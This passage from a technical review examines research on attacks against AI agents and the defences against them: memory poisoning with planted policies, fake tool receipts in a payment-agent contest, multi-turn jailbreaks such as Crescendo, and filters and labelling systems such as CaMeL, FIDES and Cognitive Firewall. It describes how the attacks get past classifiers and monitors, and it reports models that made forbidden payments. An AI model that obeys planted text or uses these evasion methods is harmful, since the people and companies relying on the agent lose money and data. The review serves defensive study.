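In the paper's table, two of the four safety classifiers, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian, flagged nothing. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the finished reports, and WildGuard flagged 30% of the reports and 14.3% of the documents at upload. This contradicts the abstract, which reports that the four classifiers made no detections at 510 checkpoints. That count covers AprielGuard alone, the only one of the four trained specifically on memory poisoning, and the body of the paper gives it as 508.

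AprielGuard's failure is still serious, because it caught all ten texts in the style of MINJA and AgentPoison. Ahad and colleagues attribute the misses to the policy format. To test this, they rewrote five of the documents as blunt orders. WildGuard blocked four, but AprielGuard and Granite Guardian blocked only one each, so the format can't be the main reason AprielGuard missed the policies.

The abstract also reports that agents cited the planted document as an authority in 59 of 65 "valid entries". An entry is valid if it got past AprielGuard and Granite Guardian, was retrieved for at least two of the three agents, and increased disclosure. This definition excluded only five documents, all of which got past both classifiers. GPT-OSS-20B disclosed the identifier just as often without them. Counting them as failures would lower the citation rate to 59 of 70, or 84%, and the average increase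 in disclosure from 69 points to 64.

A bigger problem is that the two measures of disclosure disagree. A search for the name of the prohibited field found it in 19.49% of outputs, whereas a language model acting as judge found a disclosure in 87.7%. The judge may have counted reports that gave the same identifier under another name, or reports that disclosed nothing. This makes it hard to know how many reports would have broken the rules.

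For the long-run test, the researchers ran the 14 most effective documents on four models, giving 56 combinations, and measured disclosure at the start and after five, ten and twenty sessions. In 36 of the 56 combinations, every agent was disclosing the identifier by session five, and the average barely changed after that. The claim of "full effect within five sessions" therefore holds for about two-thirds of the combinations, all of which used documents already known to work well. The claim that the effect lasts indefinitely was not tested beyond twenty sessions in this test.

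### Finding the document responsible

A company whose agents start putting customer numbers in reports would probably suspect the model and retrain it. If the cause is a planted document, the problem will come back. Ahad and colleagues tested three existing methods for diagnosing agents on the records of 64 such failures. The first attributed half of the failures to the model, the second attributed all of them to the model, and the third classified every case as ambiguous.

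The researchers also offer a proof that no audit of the model can distinguish a poisoned store from a badly trained model. In the proof, they replace the planted document with harmless filler and assert that nothing in the logs would reveal the difference. But their logs include the text that each agent retrieved, so an investigator could read the fake policy there and ask the compliance department whether it wrote the policy. The proof therefore applies only when auditors ignore the retrieved text or can't tell a fake policy from a real one.

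Their own method of diagnosis is much more practical. The software removes one document from the store, starting with those that agents retrieve most often, and reruns the agents three times to allow for chance. If most of the runs no longer produce the violation, the removed document is probably the cause. Otherwise the software puts it back and tries the next.

This method identified the planted document in 21 of 24 cases (87.5%) and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless cases. The researchers excluded a 25th case because they couldn't reproduce the violation. In the three misses, GPT-OSS-20B kept disclosing patient identifiers after the document was gone, apparently because it was copying earlier outputs in the store.

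These figures come from the sixth version of the experiment. The first version found the document in 76% of all 25 cases. Between versions, the researchers increased the number of repeated runs and replaced one document that had produced unclear results. They stopped once the results met their targets, so the method needs a test on new documents. It would also miss an attacker who planted two copies of a rule, since removing either copy leaves the other in place.

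### Whether evasion weakens the attack

Ahad and colleagues also propose a monitor that ignores what a document contains and looks at how widely agents retrieve it. A genuine policy on invoices should come up mainly when an agent asks about invoices. The planted policies came up for all three agents, which were asking about different things. The researchers score a document $m$ as

$$\operatorname{WRC}(m) = \frac{1}{|Q|(|Q|-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} d(q_i, q_j)\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[m \text{ is retrieved for both } q_i \text{ and } q_j\big]$$

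$Q$ is the set of the agents' queries, and $d$ measures how different two queries are on a scale from 0 to 2. A document that comes up for only one query scores zero. The planted documents scored 1.485 or 1.544, and eight genuine ones scored zero. (The formula must differ from the one in the researchers' code, because the average difference between three queries can't exceed 1.5. The code may add the differences up without averaging them.)

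An attacker could evade the monitor by writing a narrower document, but Ahad and colleagues argue that fewer agents would then retrieve it, so the attack would do less harm. They state this as a theorem and call the monitor immune to adaptive attacks. The paper proves its theorem about audits but not this one. It instead reports an experiment with 25 rewritten documents, in which 11 escaped the monitor but none of those 11 still worked as an attack.

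Across the 25, drops in the score correlated with drops in attack success at 0.858. The correlation was only 0.377 in an earlier version of the experiment, and the researchers attribute the lower figure to the document they later replaced.

The argument holds for an attacker who plants a single document and needs several agents to obey it. The researchers acknowledge that he could instead plant three narrow documents, one for each agent. Many attackers need only one agent. For example, a fraudster who changes the printing supplier's bank details wants his text to come up only when somebody pays that supplier, so a narrow document suits him. The monitor may also flag genuine rules that apply to everybody, and eight documents are too few to tell how often it would.

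### CaMeL and labels within one session

Another defence is to assume that some hostile text will get through and to limit its effects. The software labels each piece of text with where it came from and how far to trust it, then checks the label before the agent acts. This approach, called information-flow control, is decades older than language models. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes its simplest form, in which data is labelled either trusted or untrusted and anything derived from both is untrusted. A second label records who may read the data.

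CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, applies this to agents by splitting the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from an email or a web page, a quarantined model without any tools extracts it.
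4. The interpreter stores the extracted value with a label for its source and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

For the invoice, the plan would be to read the supplier's email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. An instruction in the email to forward the user's mailbox would fail, because only the quarantined model reads the email and the plan contains no such step. An instruction could at most change an extracted value, such as the account number. The new number would still have a label showing that it came from an email, and a policy could refuse to pay an account from that source.

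FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, works in much the same way. It also lets the planning model send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question about untrusted text, on the theory that a yes-or-no answer is unlikely to contain an attack.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They report that 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without policies and none against FIDES with its policies. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers reviewed these cases and decided they weren't real injections. Their reasons for discounting such cases include that the policy had blocked or permitted the action. They also discount attacks that changed some text without changing what the agent did, although a planted false fact only needs to change text to succeed.

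### Keeping the label after the session ends

FIDES keeps its labels in the working memory of one session, so an untrusted document that the agent saves to a store comes back in the next session without its label. Ahad and colleagues tested this with 22 planted documents on five models. FIDES blocked 108 of the 110 document-model combinations in the first session but only nine in the second, and those nine would have done no harm anyway.

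Their remedy is for the software to save each uploaded document with a label marking it as external, so the label stays with the document in every later session. This blocked 107 of the 110 combinations (97%) in the second session.

The label only determines which documents the software filters. When the software retrieves a labelled external document, it deletes phrases that match a fixed pattern, roughly a word such as "must" or "include" followed by a word such as "field" or "identifier". The researchers concede that an attacker could get past this filter by rewording his policy. The filter would also delete such phrases from a real policy that somebody uploads in the normal way.

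The 97% figure is also hard to reconcile with another table in the paper. In a set of 55 demonstrations, the defence blocked all 24 attacks on financial reports. On health records, it blocked one of eight with Mistral 7B and none of eight with GPT-OSS-20B, although the label survived every time. The researchers think the two models inferred from other records in the store that patient identifiers belonged in the reports.

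Summaries also remain a problem. When an agent saves a summary of an external document, the software labels the summary as internal because the agent wrote it. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *MemLineage* that a digital signature on each record wouldn't close it, because the signature would correctly show that the agent wrote the summary.

The system tracks where each record in the agent's memory came from. It links each new record to the records that were in the context window when the agent wrote it, and gives each link a strength between 0 and 1 for how much the older record influenced the new one. If a chain of strong links connects a record to an outside source, the system treats that record as untrusted. The agent can still read it, but the software blocks any sensitive action that depends on it.

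In a simulation without live language models, this stopped all three types of attack that Ouyang and Hou tried, whereas signatures alone stopped one. They also tried six banking attacks from AgentDojo on a real model. Only one succeeded with no defence, so they set up a deliberately vulnerable version of the agent. All six attacks succeeded on that version without their system, and none succeeded with it. The tests were small, and none used an attack adapted to the defence.

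An attacker would probably target the link strengths. In one simulation, the first link had a strength of 0.9, and each later one was 30% weaker than the last. Counting links above 0.30 as strong was enough to preserve the untrusted label through a single summary. After five rounds of summarising, the last link had fallen to about 0.22, and the label was lost. Ouyang and Hou had to lower the threshold to 0.10, which makes the system more likely to treat harmless records as untrusted.

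### The cost in usefulness

Costa and colleagues measured how many ordinary tasks their agents completed when nobody was attacking them. All the agents in the table used GPT-4o.

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
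| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In three of the four areas, FIDES regained much of the task completion that an ordinary agent lost under the policies, but it still completed only about half of the banking and Slack tasks. Some of the failures occurred because GPT-4o often confused the names of the variables in which FIDES hides untrusted text. Switching to o1, a stronger model at the time, raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%, and today's models would presumably do better still. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67% for CaMeL on the same benchmark and notes that running two models adds delay and expense.

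A better model can't remove the rest of the loss of usefulness, because many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and do what it said, which the policies are meant to prevent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that coding agents have the same difficulty, since they often have good reason to follow outside documentation. It suggests looser rules for documentation that a known maintainer has signed.

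Untrusted labels also tend to spread. An agent that reads one web page and then writes ten notes may end up with ten untrusted notes, and after a few weeks most of its memory could be untrusted. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes labeling each record according to what went into it, because giving everything from a session the worst label in that session would make most of the memory unusable. But a model's output can draw on anything in its context window, so labeling a record requires an estimate of which parts mattered. This is the same problem as the uncertain link strengths in MemLineage.

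### A false fact with no instruction

Suppose somebody changes only the account number in the supplier's entry in the shared folder. The entry contains no command for a filter to find. Whether an origin label helps depends on how the company has labelled the folder. If the folder counts as trusted because employees maintain it, CaMeL will pay the fraudster even though every label is correct. If it counts as untrusted, a strict policy will stop the payment. One of the example policies from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids any transfer whose recipient or amount came from an untrusted source. That policy would also block payment of every genuine invoice that arrives by email unless a person approved each one, and people who approve dozens of payments a day soon stop reading them.

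Labels help even less when the agent only answers a question. FIDES checks its policies before tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless by default. A PoisonedRAG passage that produces a wrong answer would therefore violate no policy, even if the user then made the payment himself. Tallam and Miller want CaMeL to scan its replies for suspicious instructions and links, but a wrong account number is neither. AM-Sentry, the defence against GhostWriter, has a similar weakness with plain facts.

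For actions such as payments, a more promising approach is to decide in advance which source to trust for each detail. MemLineage can check the arguments of a tool call against such rules and replace a suspect value with one from an approved source. The agent could take the amount from the invoice but the account number only from the company's accounting system, which the agent can't edit. A document planted in the shared folder could then no longer redirect a payment. If the supplier changed banks, an employee would have to confirm the new number with the supplier and enter it by hand.

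## Trust built over many messages, and filters that read one at a time

An attacker who can talk to an agent sees each reply and can adjust the next message, while one who plants a document has to guess how the agent will react. An agent's user can always talk to it, and so can any customer if a company puts the agent on its website. If the agent answers email, a supplier or a stranger can write to it. Other agents can also talk to it, for example when one company's purchasing agent negotiates with another company's sales agent.

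These attackers' messages don't all have the same rank. A customer's words arrive as user messages, while a correspondent's emails arrive as tool output, which ranks lower. Another agent's messages may get either rank, depending on the harness. Most experiments on long conversations let the attacker type user messages, so they are weaker evidence about a fraudster who emails somebody else's assistant.

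### How a late request comes to look settled

A fraudster might introduce a colleague in billing before sending an AI office assistant new bank details. By then, the context window already contains a real order, a named contact and a reason for the contact to write. The assistant has verified only the order, but the message with the bank details is consistent with the rest of the conversation.

A claim of authority can gain trust faster than a long series of messages. *Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) treats such claims as a separate channel of manipulation, because a user who claims to be a developer, a doctor or an auditor can make a restricted request look legitimate. The paper cites research in which models deferred more to social signs of authority and expertise than to a message's formal role.

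The agent's own replies also help the attacker. Suppose the agent has promised to update the supplier's record once the new details arrive. That promise stays in the context window, marked as the agent's own words, and refusing the details would contradict it. A filter on incoming messages doesn't check the promise, because the attacker didn't write it. ChatInject's forged conversations imitated this kind of agreement inside a single tool result, whereas in a real conversation the attacker gets the agent to write it.

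Some attacks spread the harm over several messages without building any trust. ActorAttack, which Guida and colleagues use in their tests, splits a forbidden goal into questions that are each harmless on their own. The attacker then combines the answers.

### Five messages that each pass

Suppose a single-turn filter gives every message a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. The scores in this table are invented.

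| Message to the assistant | Risk score | Total so far | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier asks whether an order arrived | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The supplier introduces a colleague who handles billing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| The colleague asks when the next payment is due | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| The colleague mentions that the firm is changing banks | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| The colleague sends a new account number | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

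The filter passes all five messages. Averaging the scores would make the attack even easier, because the attacker could open with five more pleasantries at 0.05 each and lower the final average to 0.125. A filter that blocked the conversation once its total score rose to more than 0.8 would stop the fifth message, but it would also block a genuine customer who sent 17 messages at 0.05 each.

Neither calculation can recover what the filter missed by scoring the messages separately. The only evidence that the colleague exists is an earlier message from the same fraudster, and a filter must process the two messages together to detect this.

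### Crescendo and the human attackers of 2024

Much of the early work on such attacks concerned chatbots. Crescendo, a jailbreak that Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced in 2024, opens with an innocuous question and escalates gradually by building on the model's own replies. In the same year, Li and colleagues tested defences against human attackers who worked over several turns. According to Guida and colleagues, the attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, against defences that had kept the success rate of single-turn attacks below 10%.

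The single-turn attacks were automated, while humans carried out the multi-turn attacks, so some of the gap may come from human ingenuity rather than the number of messages.

Recorded attack conversations also work less well when researchers replay them on a different model. Guida and colleagues sent 50 Crescendo conversations and 50 human-written ones to Mistral, a small open model, with no defence in place. The human-written attacks got a harmful answer in 74% of cases and the Crescendo attacks in only 10%. The later messages in a Crescendo attack build on what the original model said, but Mistral gave its own answers. A live attacker would have adapted to those answers, so 10% probably understates the danger.

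### A payment agent attacked in one message and in many

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) measured how often such attacks led an agent to make a forbidden payment. From March to August 2026, members of the public chatted with a payment agent in a simulated bank and tried to make it pay someone its rules didn't allow. The contest had a prize pool of $6,500 and produced 4,371 usable attacks from 1,128 sessions, nearly all of them in one week in March.

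Uchibeke then replayed the attacks on 14 models from eight companies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. One replay sent only the attacker's last message, and the other sent all the attacker's messages in order. The contest had five levels with different payment rules. At Levels 2 to 4, the agent could pay only one or three approved recipients, so a payment to anyone else was a clear failure. The software counted these failures from the tool-call records, without needing a model to judge the outcome.

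The table gives forbidden payments at those three levels, with nothing but the model to prevent them. It combines the six smallest categories.

| Kind of attack | Last message only | All messages |
|---|---|---|
| Forged data, including fake tool results | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
| Claimed authority | 5 of 18,885 | 13 of 17,666 |
| Direct request for a transfer | 1 of 13,188 | 3 of 12,730 |
| Six other kinds | 3 of 5,067 | 2 of 4,939 |
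| Total | 10 of 39,324 | 130 of 37,518 |
| Total without forged data | 9 of 37,140 | 18 of 35,335 |

Sending the whole conversation raised the success rate nearly fourteenfold, from about 0.03% to 0.35%. Without the forged-data category, the rate only doubled, from about 0.02% to 0.05%.

Almost the entire difference comes from 103 attempts in eight sessions, all at Level 2. The attackers included a fake receipt in their own messages, formatted as though the bank's tool for verifying recipients had already run and approved the payee. Uchibeke explains that this changes what the model treats as already checked, rather than its willingness to break a rule. If the model accepts the receipt, the payment appears to follow the rules.

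With all messages replayed, these attempts produced 111 forbidden payments in 1,441 tests, or about 8%. Seven of the 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3 and both DeepSeek models, made such payments, in about 15% of their tests. The other seven, including all three Claude models and both Gemini models, made none.

Replaying only the last message produced one forbidden payment in 532 tests. The 532 tests correspond to 38 attacks on 14 models, so in the remaining 65 attacks the receipt was presumably in an earlier message, which this replay left out. Omitting the receipt may therefore explain part of the gap between the two replays. The earlier messages may also have made the receipt more convincing, but the published totals don't separate these explanations.

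A fake receipt closely resembles the forged role markers in ChatInject. It is a poor example of trust built from messages that each look harmless, because it sits in a single message, where a single-turn filter could look for it. The claimed-authority category is a closer match for gradual trust-building, and its success rate nearly tripled. But that means 13 payments instead of five, and a few persistent participants could account for the change.

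Successes were concentrated in a few sessions. All 140 forbidden payments came from 24 of the 790 sessions at these levels, and 67 of them came from one session. Most of the successful attacks failed on other models. When all messages were replayed, 73 of 2,809 attacks worked on at least one model, and none worked on more than five.

Uchibeke warns against using these results to generalise about multi-turn attacks, since they come from one domain and count completed payments instead of refusals. In two jailbreak benchmarks from 2026, MT-JailBench and MultiBreak, multi-turn attacks were better at getting past refusals than single-turn ones. Uchibeke doesn't dispute this, but argues that a small group of similar attacks can produce a large average gain, so researchers should report results by technique.

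The low success rates also don't show that a patient attacker would fail. The replay sent fixed messages, as in the Crescendo test, so nobody could adapt them to each model's replies. The incentives were also weak, since Level 2 had no prize and $5,000 of the prize money was for Level 5, where the agent had no permission to pay anyone and no participant won.

### A check that ignores the conversation

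Uchibeke ran the same attacks with a small program between the model and the payment tool. The program checked every payment against the level's rules and ignored the conversation. In 69,297 tests at Levels 2 to 4, no forbidden payment went through. Among tests matched by model, attack and type of replay, 105 forbidden payments went through without the program and none did with it.

A working check against a list of approved recipients will always refuse anyone who isn't on the list, so the zero mainly confirms that the program worked and that the agent couldn't get around it. Uchibeke founded the company that develops this check, and has released the data so others can recount the results. The program still let through payments in 25,370 of the tests. But every request came from an attack, so the study doesn't measure how often the check would block a legitimate customer.

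The fraudster with the new bank details would fail here, however long he had spent winning the assistant's trust, because his account isn't on the list. He would have to persuade whoever maintains the list to add it.

The check gives less protection when the harm doesn't involve a forbidden recipient. At Level 4, agents without the check requested a payment in 79.4% of tests, almost always to the one approved recipient. Level 4's rules allowed such payments, so the study didn't count them as failures, and a benchmark that counted every request as a success for the attacker would be badly misleading. Uchibeke didn't determine whether the attackers had any right to the payments they obtained. Checking recipients against a list can't establish that, and it can't stop an agent from revealing a customer's private details in its reply.

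### Filters that read the whole conversation

Filters that also read earlier messages are meant for harms of this kind, which no simple rule on payments can describe. TurnGate (Shen and colleagues, 2026) checks the conversation so far along with the model's pending reply, and blocks the first turn at which that reply would enable harm. THRD adds up risk turn by turn, giving older turns less weight. Temporal Context Awareness (TCA) rescores the whole conversation at each turn.

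Guida and colleagues object that these filters reduce the conversation to one score or verdict, which can hide a sudden change. They cite an analysis by Corll (2026) of why averaging the risk of each turn can't work. Their own system, the Cognitive Firewall, has a separate small model answer four questions at each turn:

- What would the user actually obtain if the assistant answered?
- Is the user claiming a role or permission to unlock something?
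- Is the conversation escalating towards something harmful?
- Is the reply that the assistant has just produced harmful?

The software blocks the turn if any single answer indicates danger, rather than averaging the answers. It asks the first three questions before the protected model runs, so it can often stop an attack before there is a reply to inspect.

Guida and colleagues tested this on the undefended Mistral model from their replay, using 50 conversations for each kind of attack and 120 harmless prompts that look harmful. The first three figures in each row are attack success rates.

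| Defence | Crescendo | ActorAttack | Human-written | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 74% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3, reads single messages | 0% | 36% | 38% | 3% |
| ShieldGemma, reads single messages | 0% | 22% | 44% | 18% |
| Granite Guardian, reads single messages | 0% | 20% | 26% | 21% |
| THRD-style, one score for the conversation | 0% | 20% | 40% | 22% |
| TCA-style, one score for the conversation | 6% | 24% | 50% | 14% |
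| Cognitive Firewall | 0% | 2% | 14% | 8% |

All three single-message filters stopped every Crescendo attack, although Crescendo is the standard example of an attack that such filters miss. These filters checked the model's replies as well as the user's messages, and a harmful reply looks harmful regardless of what came before it. Reading the whole conversation did not in itself make a filter better, since both filters that gave the conversation one overall score did worse than Granite Guardian on the human-written attacks.

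This doesn't establish that the single score was their weakness. Guida and colleagues built their own versions of THRD and TCA from published descriptions, set the thresholds by hand and left out one part of THRD. They had also used some of the test conversations to develop the Cognitive Firewall's prompts, but the firewall did about as well on new conversations, letting through 4% of the ActorAttack conversations and 14% of the human-written ones. Its lead over Granite Guardian on the human-written attacks was small enough that it could be due to chance.

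The researchers also switched off one question at a time. Without the question about escalation, attack success rose only from 2% to 4% on ActorAttack and from 14% to 16% on the human-written attacks. Without the check on the reply, it rose to 16% and 32%, respectively. Reading the history mostly stopped attacks earlier, as in 48 of the 50 Crescendo conversations, while the check on the reply prevented more of the harm.

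These results are less encouraging for agents than for chatbots. Instructions for making a weapon are recognisably dangerous, but an order to pay a supplier looks the same whether the account belongs to the supplier or an attacker. An agent's filter may therefore need the conversation history more than the results suggest.

Guida and colleagues tested the question about claimed authority separately, using 16 attacks that relied on an invented role or permission. The Cognitive Firewall blocked 12 of them and none of ten harmless messages that mentioned a role. It mostly missed fake credentials, which it accepts by design to avoid refusing genuine professionals. For the same reason, it would probably accept a fraudster who merely says he handles billing.

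The 8% false alarm rate covers only single prompts. Nobody has measured the rate for harmless multi-turn conversations, which could be much higher because each turn is another chance for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly blocked 1% of harmless turns, independently of each other, it would interrupt about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations. The Cognitive Firewall also makes up to four extra model calls per turn, all to a single model that reads the attacker's text. An injection aimed at that model could change all its answers together, and Guida and colleagues didn't test for this.

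The accuracy of a filter that reads whole conversations also depends on the model it uses. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke had two models judge every transcript and compared their verdicts with the recorded tool calls. Across all five levels, Grok 4.6 found 99.1% of the confirmed outcomes, while Mistral Medium 3.5 found 64.4%.

### Measuring a change inside the model

A filter can also track the model's internal state over a conversation. *NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) does this for agents that hold private information. In its main example, an insurance assistant has access to a customer's personal details but may share only some of them with an insurance agent. The attacker steers the conversation over many turns towards a detail the assistant may not share.

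Let $a_t$ be the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one chosen layer, after it has processed the user's first $t$ messages. Das and Fioretto call the change from one turn to the next the activation velocity:

$$v_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$$

They train a simple classifier to tell the changes in attacks from the changes in harmless conversations. Its weights $w$ give a direction in which attacks tend to push the model. The filter measures how far each change goes in that direction and adds up the results:

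$$C_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \langle v_k, w \rangle = \langle a_t - a_0, w \rangle$$

The software stops the reply when $C_t$ passes a threshold. The second equality holds because the intermediate states cancel, so the score depends only on the model's starting and current states. Because the filter doesn't divide by the number of turns, twenty harmless messages don't dilute a sudden change at the end. However, a change in one direction cancels an earlier change in the opposite direction, so an attacker who mixed probing questions with reassuring ones might be able to keep the score below the threshold.

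Das and Fioretto compared three filters on insurance conversations of 20 turns each.

| Filter | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroFilter | 0% | 0.05% as printed |
| Agentic network firewall, several model-based filters | 2.5% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65% | 100% |

The 0.05% false alarm rate can't be right, because the test included at most 40 harmless conversations and a single false alarm would make the rate at least 2.5%. The figure may be a proportion, which would mean a rate of 5%, although the paper's text describes no loss of usefulness.

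The competing filters' results are also less damning than they look. Llama Guard flagged every harmless conversation but only about a third of the attacks, which suggests it was badly suited to the task, not just unable to follow a conversation. The network firewall failed on harmless conversations because it removed all the customer's important details, including those the assistant needed.

NeuroFilter's clearest advantage is its speed. It added 0.063 milliseconds to each turn, compared with 379 milliseconds for Llama Guard and 2.82 seconds for the network firewall. A company could run it on every message without a noticeable delay.

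The filter works only where the company can inspect the model's activations, which it usually can't do with a model rented through a vendor's interface. Das and Fioretto also found that the direction associated with a privacy violation depends on the context, so a filter trained for insurance may not recognise an attack on a calendar assistant. Their results don't cover payments. If a fraudster politely sends an account number, the model's activations might shift very little, since nothing about the message looks wrong.

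### Attacks spread over separate sessions

Even a perfect conversation filter can check only one message at a time if the attacker starts a new conversation for each one. *Transient Turn Injection* (Rayhan and Jahan, 2026) tested this on chat models. An attacking model made an opening request and nine follow-ups, basing each follow-up on the target's previous answer. The target received every request as a separate conversation, so neither it nor its filter could see the earlier ones.

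Rayhan and Jahan recommend that services combine a user's requests before judging them. The software would have to recognise that the requests come from the same person, which an attacker could make difficult by using several accounts.

The method suits an attacker who wants to collect information in pieces. It is much less useful for building trust, because a target that keeps no memory of earlier sessions also loses whatever it accepted in them.

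A memory store removes that obstacle. If the assistant saves a note about the new billing contact after the first exchange and another about the change of bank a week later, trust builds across sessions even though no single conversation escalates. Slides from a 2026 OWASP conference list such incremental attacks, under the name "cognitive drift", among five ways to corrupt an agent's memory.

Researchers at the University of Regina and the University of Calgary simulated 2,614 multi-step attacks on agents with memory. They compared slow drift with attacks they call chain poisoning, policy rewriting and backdoor triggering. In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, the Regina researcher reports that slow-drift and backdoor attacks could pass evaluations of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. The risk didn't always rise steadily, since an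 agent could behave more suspiciously at one stage and less so at the next before the attack took effect.

If that pattern is common, a filter that triggers only on a steady rise in risk would miss some attacks, and a security team might mistake a quiet period for a failed attack. The article supports the claim that slow drift can evade step-by-step checks, but it gives no success or detection rates, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The attacks were also simulated. The researchers suggest testing agents over whole sequences of interactions, which is a way to evaluate agents rather than a filter that a company could install.

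In a second paper, *MemPoison*, Gao and colleagues (2026) say one reason checks on single records fail is that a record can be harmless when the agent saves it and become harmful only when the agent later retrieves it with others. For example, neither the note about the billing contact nor the note about the change of bank would redirect a payment alone. They argue that defences should consider the context in which the agent uses a memory instead of filtering it once at the start.

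*DriftGuard* (2026) proposes one way to do this, a detector that estimates how much each record retrieved from memory changed the agent's behaviour, whether or not the record's wording looks suspicious. Ahad and colleagues' method, which removes one document at a time, would need at least 20 extra runs for 20 retrieved records, which is slow for an agent that has to answer a customer.

The order of an agent's actions is easier to monitor than the content of its messages. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied attacks that use a poisoned memory to send information to the wrong address. If the agent looks up addresses with a visible memory tool, a successful attack requires it to recall a fact before sending an email, and software can look for that sequence without reading any messages. This wouldn't work on a product such as ChatGPT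 that loads every memory automatically, because there is no lookup to detect. The same sequence would also appear often in legitimate work at an office where the assistant routinely takes colleagues' addresses from memory.

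## What existing tests cover for each route

Most of the experiments on forged role markers and origin labels used either AgentDojo or InjecAgent, two benchmarks (sets of test cases with a fixed scoring method) from 2024. Both were built around attacks that take effect immediately, so they suit some of the three routes much better than others.

### One session and one planted text

An AgentDojo case combines an ordinary user task, such as summarising unread email, with a task the attacker wants done. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the software puts the payload where a stranger's text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. When the agent finishes, ordinary code rather than a model checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the attacker's email was sent or the money moved. AgentDojo also gives the agent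 the attacker's task as a normal user request, which shows whether the agent can do it at all.

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, and describes its own attacks as relatively simple. InjecAgent is even simpler, because it checks for a single tool call after one poisoned tool result.

Suppose the planted email gives a false account number for the printing supplier, and the agent saves it to memory. No money has moved when the session ends, so AgentDojo would record a failed attack. It would give the same score to an agent that ignored the number and to one that will pay the fraudster next month. Yang and colleagues found that a payload can score worse in the first session because an attacker has tuned it for later ones.

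A single planted text also gives the attacker no chance to answer the agent, so neither benchmark measures pressure that builds over a conversation. Both work well for testing forged role markers, which take effect immediately, but the researcher has to supply the markers. ChatInject often succeeded against models that had resisted plain commands, so a good score on the benchmarks' original attacks is weak evidence that an agent can resist forged markers.

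### MPBench and its two sessions

Dash and colleagues built MPBench to measure what happens after the first session. A language model wrote its 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones from templates. In the first session, the agent does a task that involves a poisoned document, email or web page. A judge model then inspects the memory store for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. In the second session, the user makes a related request, and the judge checks whether the agent's reply or actions reflect the poison.

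The cases cover all four triggers for writing to memory: explicit instructions, standing policies, compaction and reusable procedures. Dash and colleagues attribute the attacks to nine weaknesses:

- Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data and loses track of which source a statement came from.
- Two are in the prompts. The policy on what to save is vague, and the instructions for compaction don't distinguish trusted sources from untrusted ones.
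- Five are in the software. Nothing checks a record before the agent saves it, all sources share one context window, and an outsider can trigger compaction by sending a long text. Nothing checks new procedures either, and when the agent revises a poisoned procedure, it builds on the attacker's step.

The table gives results for the six attack classes. The first figure in each pair is the write rate. The second is the share of written poisons that affected the second session, so it combines retrieval and use.

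| Attack class | What the attacker plants | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | A request to remember something | 18.25%, 44.23% | 42.67%, 86.33% |
| Conditional command | A request to save something once the user says a word such as "yes" | 67.89%, 13.79% | 76.00%, 92.76% |
| Repetition before compaction | One claim, at least three times in different words | 45.10%, 11.31% | 85.17%, 69.86% |
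| Plausible fact | A false fact or policy, with no command | 8.33%, 5.93% | 64.50%, 42.12% |
| False precedent | A record of a past task that includes the attacker's step | 31.67%, 11.72% | 73.33%, 35.45% |
| Poisoned procedure | A workflow that the agent saves as a reusable skill | Not applicable | 58.33%, 61.67% |

On OpenClaw, the agent was nearly four times as likely to save the poisoned content when the command was conditional on the user saying "yes" as when it was immediate. Rehberger used the same technique on Gemini.

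The paper reports an average attack success rate of 50.46% and an average retrieval success rate of 41.05%, but each covers only one stage of an attack. Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives the chance that an attack works from start to finish, which is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. The paper's averages describe neither agent well, mainly because HERMES loads its memory into every session while OpenClaw has to search for it. On OpenClaw, a plausible fact passed both stages in only about three of 600 cases.

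All of these results come from one model, GPT-OSS-120B. For email, Slack and web pages, the researchers pasted the payload next to the user's request, with a label instructing the agent to treat the payload as untrusted data. A real agent would fetch the text with a tool and might get no such warning, so write rates in real use could be higher.

Dash and colleagues link each attack class to several of the nine weaknesses but didn't repair the weaknesses one at a time, so a developer can't tell from the benchmark results which repair would help most. They also claim that an agent makes a poisoned procedure more effective with each revision, but the benchmark's single follow-up session doesn't test this.

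### Which defences failed on MPBench

Dash and colleagues report their four detectors' results for two groups of attacks, not for each of the six classes. They count explicit commands, conditional commands and repetition as having recognisable patterns, and the other three classes as lacking them.

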